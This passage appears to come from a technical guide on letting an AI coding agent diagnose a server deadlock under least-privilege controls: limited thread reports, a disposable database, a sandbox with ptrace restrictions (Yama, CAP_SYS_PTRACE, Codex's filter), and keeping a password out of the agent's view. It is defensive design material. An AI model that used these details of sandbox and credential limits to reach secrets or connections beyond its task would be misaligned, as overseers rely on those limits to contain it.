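Attaching a debugger directly to the server would give the agent far more access than it needs, because it could read the password and use the server's open connection to the database. With a core dump, the agent couldn't use the connection, but the dump would probably still contain the password. The limited report excludes both the password and the connection.

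Some servers can produce the report without an outside debugger. Python and Java, for instance, have built-in ways to print where every thread is waiting. If the server supports one of these, the developer or harness can use it after checking that the output contains no variable values.

Suppose the report shows most threads waiting for a database connection, while a thread that already has one is waiting for a lock. The agent reads the source code and finds that some requests take the lock before getting a connection, while others do the reverse. The server may have a deadlock, in which each thread waits for something another thread holds.

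#### Testing the explanation in a separate copy

The agent can now start its own copy of the server. Each choice in the setup has a specific purpose:

- The disposable database contains invented data, and its password works nowhere else, so the agent gains nothing valuable by reading it.
- The sandbox allows the server to connect only to that database, which protects the shared one from mistakes.
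- The agent starts the server under the debugger and pauses it when it hangs. It doesn't have to attach later, so Yama can stay at level 1.
- The agent has no CAP_SYS_PTRACE, because an ordinary process can already debug a program it starts.

The agent can test its explanation more quickly by giving the server fewer database connections. If the explanation is right, the hang should appear much sooner. The debugger can then show which thread holds the lock and which threads hold the connections. The agent changes the code so that every request takes the lock and a connection in the same order, then runs the test again.

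If the sandbox blocks ptrace, as Codex's filter does, the agent can debug a Python server with Python's own debugger. For a server written in C or C++, the developer can put the copy in a disposable virtual machine that allows ptrace. Running the agent without a sandbox on the developer's computer would also work, but it would be much riskier.

#### Returning to the shared database

A fix that passes its tests in the copy may still fail on the original server. The harness should restart the original with the new code, and the developer should check that it runs well past 20 minutes with the shared database. The agent can see whether the tests pass without seeing the password.

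If the copy never hangs, the cause may depend on the shared database's contents or on several people using it at once. The developer could copy a small, cleaned set of the data into the disposable database, or collect another limited report from the original server. If the hang appears only occasionally, recording the copy with rr might help. If none of this works, the developer can attach a debugger to the original server and pass on the findings without the password. If the password ever appears in the agent's output, the team has to replace it.
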